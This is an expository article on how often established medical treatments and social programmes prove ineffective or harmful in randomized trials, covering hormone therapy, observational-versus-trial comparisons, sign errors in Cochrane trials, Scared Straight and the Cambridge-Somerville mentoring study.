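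The increase in heart disease was small and statistically uncertain. For every 10,000 women who took the combined treatment for a year, there were about 7 extra cases of coronary heart disease, 8 extra strokes, 8 extra clots in the lungs and 8 extra breast cancers, along with 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The final analysis of the heart results, published in 2003, lowered the hazard ratio to 1.24, with a confidence interval starting at 1.00. The trial is much stronger evidence against a 39% reduction in heart disease than for an increase.

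Critics of the trials pointed out that the participants were about 63 on average when they joined, whereas most women who take hormones start around the menopause. According to the *timing hypothesis*, estrogen helps protect healthy arteries but harms diseased ones, so the sign of its effect depends on when a woman starts treatment. In 2007, Rossouw and colleagues pooled the two trials and divided the women by time since menopause. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.76 for women within 10 years of menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.28 for those 20 or more years past it. This trend fits the hypothesis, but the confidence interval for the first group ran from 0.50 to 1.16, so a benefit to the heart is unproven even in that group.

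The timing argument has since influenced American drug labels. The US regulator, the FDA, changed the labels of all these hormone therapies in January 2003 in response to the trial results (CancerNetwork, *FDA removes black box warning for breast cancer and other indications*). On 10 November 2025, following an expert panel's recommendation, it announced that it would remove the boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a label (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). In February 2026 it approved new labels for the first six products, which removed the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. The FDA said that randomized studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start hormone therapy within 10 years of the menopause.

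The FDA did not ask companies to remove cardiovascular disease and breast cancer from the ordinary warnings section of hormone therapy labels, according to its *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026). It also kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on products that deliver estrogen alone to the whole body. The Medical Letter, a bulletin that reviews drugs for doctors, says the new labels will probably increase use among younger women and that long-term safety data on the products they commonly take would be welcome.

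### Comparisons across many treatments

Hormone therapy became famous because observational studies and randomized trials disagreed about it. Systematic comparisons also include cases where the two agree, and the largest is a Cochrane review, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*. In its latest edition, Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) combined 34 reviews covering 2,138 randomized trials and 2,785 observational studies. They divided the treatment effect in the trials by the effect in the observational studies, so a ratio of 1 means the effects were equal and a ratio above 1 means the observational studies were more favourable to the treatment. The average ratio was 1.08 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). Toews and colleagues conclude that there is little or no difference between the effects, but they rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

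An average can be near 1 even when many estimates disagree in sign, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Among 28 reviews with enough data, the pooled estimates probably had opposite signs in 10 (36%). For outcomes measured on a scale, such as blood sugar, they did in 4 of 21 comparisons (19%). The confidence intervals overlapped in all 14 cases, so none is a clear contradiction. The 36% is a share of reviews, not treatments, and some reviews pool several treatments.

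*Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* matched 54 trials with similar observational studies. The ratio of their effect estimates averaged 1.00, but the two estimates pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs.

If a treatment does nothing, two unbiased studies of it will disagree about the sign half the time by chance, since each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below zero. A reversal rate of 36% or 41% could therefore mean that observational studies are badly biased or that many of the treatments have very small effects.

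A stricter count includes only reversals in which the observational and randomized estimates differ significantly. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found such reversals in 17.6% of its drug comparisons.

Hemkens and colleagues (2016) looked for observational studies of death rates published before the first trial on the same question, which is closer to the situation of a doctor who has to decide before any trial exists. They found 16 such studies, which were followed by 36 trials with 17,275 patients. In 5 of the 16 cases (31%), the effect in the trials was in the opposite direction. On average, the observational results were 31% more favourable to the treatment than the trial results. The trials recorded only 835 deaths in total, so some of the reversals may be due to chance errors in the trials.

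The average led to a long dispute, which Sterne (2018) describes in *To coin a phrase*. Some studies compared two active treatments, and Hemkens and colleagues reversed those comparisons where necessary so that every observational study showed a benefit. Franklin and colleagues showed that this creates an apparent bias where none exists. Suppose two drugs are equally good, but by chance an observational study gives an odds ratio of 1.2 for the first against the second. Reversing the comparison gives 0.83, a benefit for the second drug. The later trial gives about 1, so the observational study appears to have overestimated the benefit. The same would happen if chance had favoured the first drug, so the errors can no longer cancel out.

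In a published correction, Hemkens and colleagues used other rules to choose the direction of each comparison, such as treating the established treatment as the control. The observational studies now looked 38% too favourable across 15 questions, with an interval from 9% to 74%. Sterne objects that they chose these rules after seeing the results, and calls for a new study with rules fixed in advance. This dispute doesn't affect the count of 5 in 16, because switching the direction of a comparison reverses both estimates, so any disagreement between them remains.

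| Comparison | Cases | Opposite directions | What counted as opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Karr | 52 claims | 5 (10%) | Significant effect in the trial |
| Toews and colleagues, yes-or-no outcomes | 28 reviews | 10 (36%) | Any difference in sign |
| Toews and colleagues, outcomes on a scale | 21 comparisons | 4 (19%) | Any difference in sign |
| Nutrition studies | 54 pairs | 22 (41%) | Not in the same direction |
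| Hemkens and colleagues | 16 questions | 5 (31%) | Any difference in sign |

Young and Karr's study has the lowest reversal rate in the table because it used the strictest definition of reversal. It is still the most pessimistic study in the literature because the trials also failed to confirm the 47 claims that they did not reverse.

### Observational studies that imitate a trial

The pessimistic and optimistic studies differ partly because they examined different claims. Patients prescribed different drugs for the same disease are usually more alike than people who take vitamins and people who don't, so comparisons between drugs leave less room for confounding.

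Better adjustment may also help, though the evidence is weak. A common method compares people with a similar *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics would receive the treatment. Toews and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.00 for observational studies that used this method and 1.07 for those that did not, but the confidence intervals overlap. All 16 observational studies that Hemkens and colleagues examined used propensity scores, and nearly a third still estimated an effect in the opposite direction from the trials.

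An observational study's design can matter as much as its statistical adjustments. In *target trial emulation*, researchers write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join and when treatment and follow-up begin, then apply those rules to existing records. This prevents *immortal time bias*, which arises when researchers credit a treatment with time that patients had to survive before they could receive it. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study that imitated a trial of early and late dialysis and, like the trial, found almost no difference in deaths. Conventional analyses that introduced errors in the timing of follow-up reversed the association.

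A similar problem affected the hormone studies. The nurses reported their hormone use every two years, so a nurse who started treatment and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire could be counted as a non-user. In 2008, Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials, comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't. Most of the apparent protection disappeared. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years (confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up.

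The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested this approach on a larger scale, using American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. The researchers registered their plans before running the analyses. The correlation between the trials' results and those of the imitations was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* reports that it was 0.93 for the 16 imitations that copied the trial's design most closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this division after the fact, so the contrast may be exaggerated. These correlations don't show how many pairs of results had opposite signs.

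In *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* (2023), Heyard, Held and colleagues found that three features of the trials accounted for most of the disagreement in 29 of these pairs. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance records don't capture it. Others made patients stop an existing drug on entry, which rarely happens in ordinary care, or tested drugs whose effects appear slowly, after many ordinary patients have stopped taking them. In such cases both results may be correct, but for slightly different questions. Heyard and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, however, and with ten candidate features and only 29 pairs, some of the fit could be due to chance.

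RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that studies of insurance records could plausibly reproduce, so its agreement with trials should be better than average. The review by Wang and colleagues was broader, with 106 pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the observational study closely imitated the trial. In half of the pairs, the two studies agreed on both the direction of the effect and its statistical significance. The other half are not necessarily all reversals, because they can include pairs in which only one result was significant.

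In all the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the researchers imitated the trial after its results had been published. They could therefore have known the right answer when they chose their methods, and may have been less likely to publish an imitation that failed. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. The observational studies in Hemkens and colleagues' sample had no trial to copy, so their 31% rate of opposite signs is probably a better guide to how observational evidence performs when nobody yet knows the answer. However, with only 16 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

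## The direction of effects across thousands of clinical trials

The last two sections used randomized trials to judge established practices and observational claims, but a trial's estimate can also have the wrong sign by chance. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) analysed the main results of 23,551 trials in Cochrane's database of systematic reviews. Its figures imply that about a fifth of the estimates have the wrong sign, but only 2% of the statistically significant ones do.

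These are rates of sign error, not sign reversal, because they compare estimates with true effects rather than with experts' beliefs. Trials of new treatments against established ones are better evidence on how often experts are wrong, because the researchers who run them usually hope the new treatment will win.

### How to recover true effects from noisy results

Van Zwet and colleagues estimated how the true effects are distributed across all 23,551 trials. They could not check the estimates one by one, because nobody knows the true effect in any of the trials.

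A trial's *z-statistic* is its estimated effect divided by the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. If the z-statistic is further from zero than 1.96 in either direction, the p-value is below 0.05. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the true effect divided by the same standard error. Because the estimate equals the true effect plus a chance error,

z-statistic = signal-to-noise ratio + noise

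where the noise follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

If no treatment had any effect, the z-statistics would be noise with a standard deviation of 1. The real ones are much more spread out, and the extra spread comes from the true effects. Van Zwet and colleagues found that a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, fits the observed z-statistics well. One curve represents 31% of the trials and has a standard deviation of 1.74. The squares of independent standard deviations add up, so subtracting 1 for the noise from 1.74² leaves 2.03, and the true signal-to-noise ratios in this group have a standard deviation of √2.03, or 1.42. Doing the same for the other three curves gives the distribution of true ratios across the database, but not the true ratio in any particular trial.

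The team then drew a million signal-to-noise ratios from this distribution and added fresh noise to each. They knew both the true effect and the estimate in each simulated trial, so they could count how often the two had the same sign.

### Low power and wrong signs

A trial's power depends only on its signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80% or 90%, and 80% requires a ratio of 2.8. Only 12% of the trials reached 80% power, and the median was 13%. Researchers choose a sample large enough to detect an effect that would matter to patients, but van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, conclude that many treatments don't have an effect that large. Low power therefore doesn't mean that most researchers planned their trials badly. Trouble recruiting patients may also contribute to it.

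In a trial with median power, the true effect is about 0.83 standard errors. If researchers repeated such a trial many times, about 20% of the estimates would have the wrong sign. Only 13% of the estimates would be significant, and 2% of those would have the wrong sign. The wrong sign is rarer among significant estimates because it takes a larger chance error to make an estimate significant in the wrong direction than to move it across zero.

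The whole database shows the same pattern. In 29% of the trials the p-value was 0.05 or less, and 98% of those had the right sign. Among the remaining 71%, the estimate had the right sign 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The overall share with the wrong sign is therefore

0.29 × 2% + 0.71 × 29% ≈ 21%

or about 5,000 of the 23,551 trials. Only about 140 of those 5,000 had a significant result.

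| p-value | Share of trials | Estimate has the wrong sign | An exact repeat would be significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 6% | 48% | 6% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 24% | 39% | 8% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 5% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 1% | 58% |
| 0.001 or less | 11% | Under 1% | 86% |

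A p-value can't provide these probabilities by itself. *Understanding p-values* (2024), a blog post by a team member, explains that the new method averages over an estimated population of real effects instead of assuming an effect of zero.

If researchers repeated every significant trial exactly, about 40% of the repeats would fail to reach significance in the same direction (last column of the table), although only 2% of the original estimates had the wrong sign. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) reports that the chance of a significant repeat is below 30% for a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05. An auditor of medical practices who recorded a reversal whenever a second trial of the same size missed significance would therefore count many treatments that work as reversals.

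Sign errors in trials also affect the comparisons with observational studies. In the matched nutrition studies, the trial and the observational study pointed in different directions in 41% of pairs. If those trials had the wrong sign as often as the ones in Cochrane's database, about 21% of the pairs would disagree even if every observational study had the right sign.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

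The method assumes that each trial's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it differs from the true effect only by chance. Publication bias and flexible analysis violate this assumption. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn think the database probably contains some of both, in which case true power is even lower than 13% and effects are exaggerated even more. In a 2024 lecture, *A New Look at P-values for RCTs*, van Zwet listed publication bias among three "thorny issues" with the work.

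The method also assumes that true effects are centred on zero, with small effects more common than large ones. The observed z-statistics are nearly symmetric around zero. The team ignored their signs, partly because the database doesn't record whether an outcome is good or bad for the patient, so a positive number could mean more recoveries or more deaths.

Anyone who uses the table to interpret a particular trial must make a third assumption, that the trial is *exchangeable* with those in the database. This means they have no prior reason to expect its signal-to-noise ratio to be unusual. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn use the example of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial that compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock. Doctors monitored either how quickly colour returned to the skin after being pressed or the level of lactate in the blood. The skin-test group had 25% fewer deaths, but the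 confidence interval ran from 45% fewer to 2% more, and the investigators concluded that the skin test did not reduce deaths. If this was a typical trial, there is a 91% chance that the skin test did reduce deaths, although the best estimate of the reduction falls from 25% to about 16%.

Exchangeability is harder to defend when a trial contradicts a trusted practice. If a trial finds that a standard treatment does harm, with a p-value of 0.03, the table gives a 5% chance that the sign is wrong. But if doctors had good evidence that the treatment helped, harm was less likely than benefit before the trial began, so the chance of a sign error is higher than 5%. If they had relied only on habit and a plausible mechanism, 5% may be about right.

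*Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, a follow-up by van Zwet and two other statisticians, used Cochrane's grouping of trials of the same treatment to check part of this work. It confirmed that trials with statistically significant results considerably exaggerate effects.

### Is a 2% error rate a crisis?

In *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that the 2% figure makes a poor case against ordinary significance tests. He notes that researchers already use these tests to decide the direction of an effect. A two-sided test at the 5% level is equivalent to two one-sided tests, one for benefit and one for harm, each with a 2.5% error rate. On this view, a 2% rate of sign errors among significant results suggests that the tests work as intended.

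He also argues that 2% may understate the rate of false results, because it doesn't count significant findings for treatments that do nothing. He fitted a different model to the same data, in which 57% of the trials tested a treatment with no effect. It fits equally well and implies that about 10% of the significant results are false. He puts the highest possible rate at 14%. A rough version of this limit follows if a quarter of the trials test treatments that work and all of these are significant, while 5% of the rest are significant by chance. Then about 29% of all trials are significant, as in the database, and about 13% of those significant results are false.

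Van Zwet replied in the comments that his model allows for effects of zero and that Schimmack was comparing two different quantities. If we assign a sign at random to each treatment that does nothing, half of the false positives have the wrong sign. Even in Schimmack's worst case, about 7% of significant results would then have the wrong sign, so their direction is still fairly reliable. The rate among all estimates is less certain. With signs assigned the same way, about 29% of all estimates in Schimmack's model have the wrong sign instead of 21%, because so many of the treatments do nothing.

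Some statisticians object to the concept of a sign error. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls it incoherent because it differs from older measures of error only in excluding the possibility that an effect is exactly zero. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculation to researchers who select results by statistical significance, though he rarely selects them that way and so rarely needs it. The distinction between a wrong sign and a false positive is still useful for counting reversals, because giving patients a drug that kills them is worse than giving them one that does nothing.

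### Whether the trial was right and whether the investigators were

None of these figures measures how often doctors or researchers were wrong about a treatment. In CAST, cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives, and the trial correctly found that they killed patients. Van Zwet and colleagues' method would count that finding as having the correct sign. The 98% and the 21% would be the same even if every treatment in the database did the opposite of what its investigators hoped and the trials showed this.

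The Cochrane review *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) looked for complete series of trials, such as every trial that one funder had paid for. Such series avoid publication bias because they include unpublished trials. The review found four series, with 743 trials and 297,744 patients.

New treatments did better than established ones slightly more than half the time and worse slightly less than half the time. On average, they reduced the odds or rate of bad outcomes on the trials' main measure by 9% (99% confidence interval 5% to 12%) and the death rate by 5% (2% to 8%). The success rate hardly changed over about 50 years. A later commentary, *Trial unpredictability yields predictable therapy gains* (2013), reported a similar result. According to *Evaluating RCTs*, the commentary covered 860 trials, including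 some by drug companies.

A new treatment that does worse than the established one may still be better than nothing. New treatments reduced bad outcomes by an average of 21% in the trials against a placebo or no treatment and 8% in the trials against an active treatment, but chance could explain the difference.

"Slightly less than half" also includes trials where the new treatment did worse by a trivial amount. Two of the group's sources allow a stricter count. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) covers the trials of Britain's public Health Technology Assessment programme. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) compares cancer trials by a Canadian public research group with those by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which had to publish all its trial results after a lawsuit.

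| Trials | Comparisons | New treatment significantly better | New treatment significantly worse | Worse, as a share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public programme | 85 | 19% | 5% | 20% |
| Canadian public cancer trials | 84 | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| GlaxoSmithKline cancer trials | 50 | 42% | 2% | 5% |

In the public trials, about a fifth of the statistically significant differences favoured the older treatment, but that fifth was only nine comparisons. The company's lower rate may not reflect better judgment, because about three-quarters of its comparisons tested drugs against nausea, and its results for those drugs were similar to the public group's.

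Many trials in the British programme did not settle whether the new treatment was better. The new treatment did better in 61% of comparisons (confidence interval 50% to 72%), including those where the difference was not statistically significant. But Dent and Raftery classed 24% of the comparisons as truly inconclusive, and in another 22% the data ruled out a benefit as large as the investigators had planned to detect.

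Sign errors pull the observed share of wins towards a half, since chance makes some better treatments look worse and some worse ones look better. If 21% of the British estimates had the wrong sign, an observed share of 61% would imply that about 69% of the new treatments were truly better. The British trials averaged more than 900 participants, so their error rate is probably lower than 21% and the correction smaller.

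Investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80% of the company's comparisons and 44% of the Canadian group's, in both cases about twice the share with a statistically significant result in its favour. Leading journals also seem to select for success. New practices succeeded 77% of the time in Prasad's audit of the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with slightly more than half the time in the Cochrane review.

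### Why the answer stays close to even

Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the success rate of just above half mostly reflects the rules for running trials, rather than researchers' ignorance about which treatments work. Doctors may ethically randomize patients only if they are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called *equipoise*. If earlier research made the new treatment a clear favourite, reviewers would object to the trial and patients would refuse to join. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* cites studies in which fewer than 3% of patients would accept randomization if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being better.

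So the trials leave out the treatments that researchers were most sure about. Researchers drop the ones that look bad, and doctors may skip the trial and adopt the ones that look excellent. When a treatment is tested, investigators still hope it will win, and they know enough to be right a little more often than wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues call these hopes "bets", which fairly describes judgments made under uncertainty but not confident recommendations. A confident recommendation could fail much less often than these trials suggest if the confidence rests on good evidence, but it could fail as often or more often if the confidence rests on habit or theory.

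The trial results alone can't show how much equipoise explains, because they would look much the same if researchers believed in their treatments and were bad at predicting their effects. About 90% of the results in the Cochrane review came from cancer research, and its 743 trials are less than 1% of all randomized trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues nevertheless expect the same pattern in other fields wherever trials are well designed and the uncertainty is real.

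### Harms that trials miss

All the estimates so far concern a trial's main outcome, which is usually the benefit investigators hoped for. A treatment can improve that outcome and still leave patients worse off because of its side effects, which trials measure less well.

Part of the problem is sample size. Investigators recruit enough patients to detect the expected benefit, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, warns that trials cannot detect differences in uncommon harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 patients, a trial that gives it to 500 people has about a 61% chance of recording no cases.

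Researchers also fail to report harms they observed. The guideline cites a review of 133 trial reports in six general medical journals, of which 27% had no information on severe side effects and 48% had none on patients who withdrew because of side effects. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a review of 11 studies that compared journal articles with unpublished documents from the same research. The articles left out between 43% and 100% of the adverse events, with a median of 64%. These omissions carry over into systematic reviews. In an analysis of 322 such reviews, 79% lacked full data on the main harm.

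Unreported harms can change the sign of a treatment's net effect. Suppose a drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients and the published articles report 4 serious bleeds. If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the drug appears to prevent a net 6 serious events per 1,000 patients. But if the articles left out 64% of the bleeds, there were about 11, and the drug does slightly more harm than good. An auditor would still have recorded a success, because the published trials reported the number of heart attacks correctly.

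This bias makes reversals to harm look rarer than they are when a treatment is compared with a placebo or no treatment. When both groups receive an active treatment, researchers may miss harms in both groups, so the error could favour either treatment.

Trials that count deaths from any cause are less likely to miss fatal side effects, because they include those deaths during follow-up whether or not anyone recognised the cause. In the GlaxoSmithKline trials, new treatments did much better on the main outcomes (odds ratio 0.61), which were mostly control of nausea or shrinkage of tumours. For survival, the odds ratio was 0.91 (99% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.13), which is compatible with either fewer or more deaths. Deaths caused by the treatment are rarer and even harder to compare. In the Canadian trials, the odds ratio for these deaths was 1.39 (interval 0.57 to 3.38), so the new treatments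 could have caused about 40% fewer than the standard ones or more than three times as many.

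## Randomized trials of social programmes

Researchers have found that some social programmes do harm and that many more make no measurable difference. The programmes tested include prison tours, mentoring and preschool, which few people expect to hurt anyone. In the largest count, which covers crime prevention, about 4% of the studies found significant harm, and 61% of the effects did not differ significantly from zero.

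### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison started a programme to frighten teenagers out of crime. Young people who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, visited the prison for about three hours. The inmates confronted them and described prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder.

A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents who went on a Scared Straight prison visit stayed out of trouble for the next three months. More than 30 US jurisdictions soon copied the programme. But Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) note in their systematic review, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, that the film had no control group.

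A later trial of the same programme showed that the 94% figure was little evidence of a benefit. The criminologist James Finckenauer randomly assigned 82 young people to visit the prison or not. Within six months, 41% of the visitors had committed new offences, compared with 11% of the controls. If the controls offended at a steady rate, about 94% of them committed no new offences in the first three months, the same share as in the film. This comparison is rough because only half of the young people in the trial had a record of offending.

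Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials of juvenile awareness programmes, reported from eight American states between 1967 and 1992. The Cochrane version of their review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, gives a total of 946 young people, almost all of them male. The sample sizes in the other version add up to 1,106, a difference equal to the 160 boys in the Texas trial.

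Seven of the trials reported what share of each group reoffended:

| Programme | Young people | Reoffended after visit | Reoffended without visit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan reformatory tours (1967) | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Illinois (1979) | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| Michigan JOLT (1979) | 227 | not given | not given | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
| Virginia Insiders (1981) | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
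| Texas Face-to-Face (1981) | 160 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
| New Jersey Scared Straight (1982) | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
| California SQUIRES (1983) | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |

All seven estimates point towards harm, which would happen only about once in 128 times if the visits made no difference. Petrosino and colleagues pooled the trials and found an odds ratio of 1.68 (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36), assuming that every programme had the same effect. Allowing the true effect to vary between programmes gave 1.72 (1.13 to 2.62).

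Suppose that 30% of young people would reoffend without a visit. The odds of reoffending are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the main result, an odds ratio of 1.68, gives odds of 0.72, or a rate of 42%. The visit would therefore lead to about 12 more reoffenders for every 100 young people, with a confidence interval of 4 to 20.

Only two of the seven trials found significant harm on their own, because the trials were too small. If a visit raises reoffending from 30% to 42%, a trial with 60 participants has roughly a 16% chance of a significant result, and one with 227 has a 47% chance. An auditor who counted significant results one trial at a time would have recorded five null results and missed most of the evidence that these programmes do harm.

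### How reliable the Scared Straight trials are

Two of the trials had serious flaws. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies that referred young people did not follow the random assignment. In the JOLT trial, the investigators dropped everyone who failed to turn up for the visit, so the remaining visitors may have differed from the controls. Petrosino and colleagues recalculated the result without these trials:

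| Trials left out | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None (effect allowed to vary) | 1.72 (1.13–2.62) |
| New Jersey | 1.47 (1.03–2.11) |
| JOLT | 1.96 (1.25–3.08) |
| Both | 1.68 (1.10–2.58) |

The estimate stays above 1 in every version, although the interval almost reaches 1 when New Jersey is left out. Seven of the nine trials also gave no details of how they randomized people.

The follow-up was short. The trials measured offending at intervals from 3 to 24 months, and the pooled analysis uses only the first measurement from each. In the Virginia trial, more than half of the participants had dropped out after a year. Most of the data come from police and court records, which miss undetected offences. In the Texas trial, boys in the programme did better than the control group by their own reports but worse by court records, though neither difference was significant.

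Nobody knows why the visits would increase crime. Petrosino and colleagues first suspected that brutal presentations backfire, but one of the largest increases came from the 1967 Michigan trial, where the boys toured a reformatory and heard no presentation. Evaluators of an Oklahoma programme doubted that the visits increase crime, arguing that if a two-hour visit is too brief to deter someone from crime, it is also too brief to encourage it.

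Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original documentary, has objected that the trials are old and the programmes have changed. Petrosino and colleagues reply that the results did not improve between 1967 and 1983, the years of the seven pooled trials, but this is weak evidence about programmes that began decades later. A new trial is unlikely, since public funders would find it hard to justify funding a programme that most researchers consider useless or harmful.

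### Why the programmes survived

Scared Straight is cheap. One programme in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant. It also appeals to people who want to prevent crime by getting tough, and it gives prisoners a way to contribute. Finckenauer called this attraction to quick, inexpensive cures for difficult social problems the "panacea phenomenon".

The people involved also believed that the visits worked. In the Illinois trial, young people, parents and teachers who answered surveys unanimously supported the programme, and the inmates were enthusiastic. However, more of the young people who visited than of the controls had further contact with the police. In California, the young people who made the visits did better on all eight measures of attitude and worse on arrests. When those results came out, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme.

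Prison staff who wrote to Petrosino and colleagues argued that the research did not apply to their own programmes. That objection is reasonable against any single trial but weaker against seven, which tested programmes ranging from guided tours to a 13-hour stay as an inmate. In 2003, a year after the review's first edition, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up a programme with prison tours for students at risk of crime. Shapiro's later television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the highest-rated programme in its channel's history.

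### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Mentoring seems even less likely than a prison visit to do harm. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, began the first large trial of mentoring in Massachusetts in the 1930s to show that a caring adult could steer a boy away from crime. In the podcast episode *When Helping Hurts*, the philosopher Geoff Sayre-McCord describes Cabot as "quite convinced" that mentoring worked, though he had no evidence.

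*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and family life, and matched them in pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend church and summer camps, and advised their families. The control group received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the study to drop some pairs in 1942, leaving 253 pairs.

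The first two follow-ups found no significant effect on crime. By 1948, 96 boys from the treatment group and 92 from the control group had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 from the treatment group and 95 from the control group had been convicted of a serious crime.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again about thirty years after the programme ended, when most were in their forties. She reported in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) that the men who had counsellors had done worse. In that paper and a 1981 analysis, she found that they were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness and stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure. They had less prestigious jobs, found their work less satisfying and were more likely to have died before the age of 35. Among men with a criminal conviction, those who had counsellors were more likely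 to have a second one.

Two-thirds of the men who answered McCord's questions about the programme nevertheless said that it had helped them, and many remembered it fondly. But none of them could know how his life would have gone without a counsellor.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

McCord's result on crime is weaker than it looks because it compares only men who had committed at least one crime, and the programme may have changed who was in that group. If counsellors had kept some boys from ever offending, the treated men who did offend would have been the more serious cases. They would have had more repeat convictions than offenders in the control group even if the programme had harmed nobody.

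The two groups may also have differed from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite the criminologist Denise Gottfredson, who compared the groups on 20 characteristics and found small differences that favoured the control group on 19 of them. Many of these characteristics overlap, so this is less surprising than 19 separate coincidences would be, but the differences could still account for part of the later gap.

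In the most recent study, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention* (2019), Welsh, Zane and colleagues traced 488 of the 506 men and found that 446 had died. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups, and they concluded that the harm McCord had observed in middle age did not persist into old age.

The mortality estimates lean towards harm but are uncertain. The death rate was 18% higher in the treatment group, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. The risk of dying before age 40 was 15% higher, with an interval from 45% lower to more than twice as high. These figures don't establish whether mentoring shortened the men's lives. The study is stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm, since no follow-up found that it prevented crime.

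### Whether grouping troubled boys did the damage

McCord considered several explanations for the harm. The one that became most influential is *deviancy training*, in which young people encourage each other's bad behaviour with attention and approval. Cabot's counsellors worked with boys individually, but they also sent some to summer camps. McCord found that much of the harm occurred among these boys.

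Counsellors chose which boys to send to the camps. If they picked the most troubled ones, those boys would have done worse than their matched controls even without the camps. McCord and her co-authors recognised this problem, but a later overview of the study, *The longitudinal experimental design and the development and prevention of criminal offending*, still reports support for deviancy training as the cause.

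*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) describes a study by Rorie and colleagues, who observed nearly 400 activities in an after-school programme. Young people often responded approvingly to each other's misbehaviour, especially when the activity had little structure. This shows how putting young people in groups could do harm, but not that they went on to commit more crime.

Welsh and Rocque also looked at whether 19 harmful crime prevention programmes had worked with people in groups or individually. Fourteen used groups, including all four programmes for juveniles. This isn't strong evidence for deviancy training, because many successful programmes for juveniles use groups too. To know whether groups are riskier, we would need to compare the share of group programmes that do harm with the share of individual programmes that do. Five of the 15 programmes for adults worked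 with people individually, so deviancy training can't explain every case.

Critics led by the psychologist Bahr Weiss argue that a weekly session adds little to the influence that delinquents' friends already have on them. Another possible cause is *labelling*, in which people whom the authorities treat as criminals come to see themselves that way. If groups cause the harm, a programme could see young people separately or add structure and adult supervision, but neither change would help much if labelling causes it.

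### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

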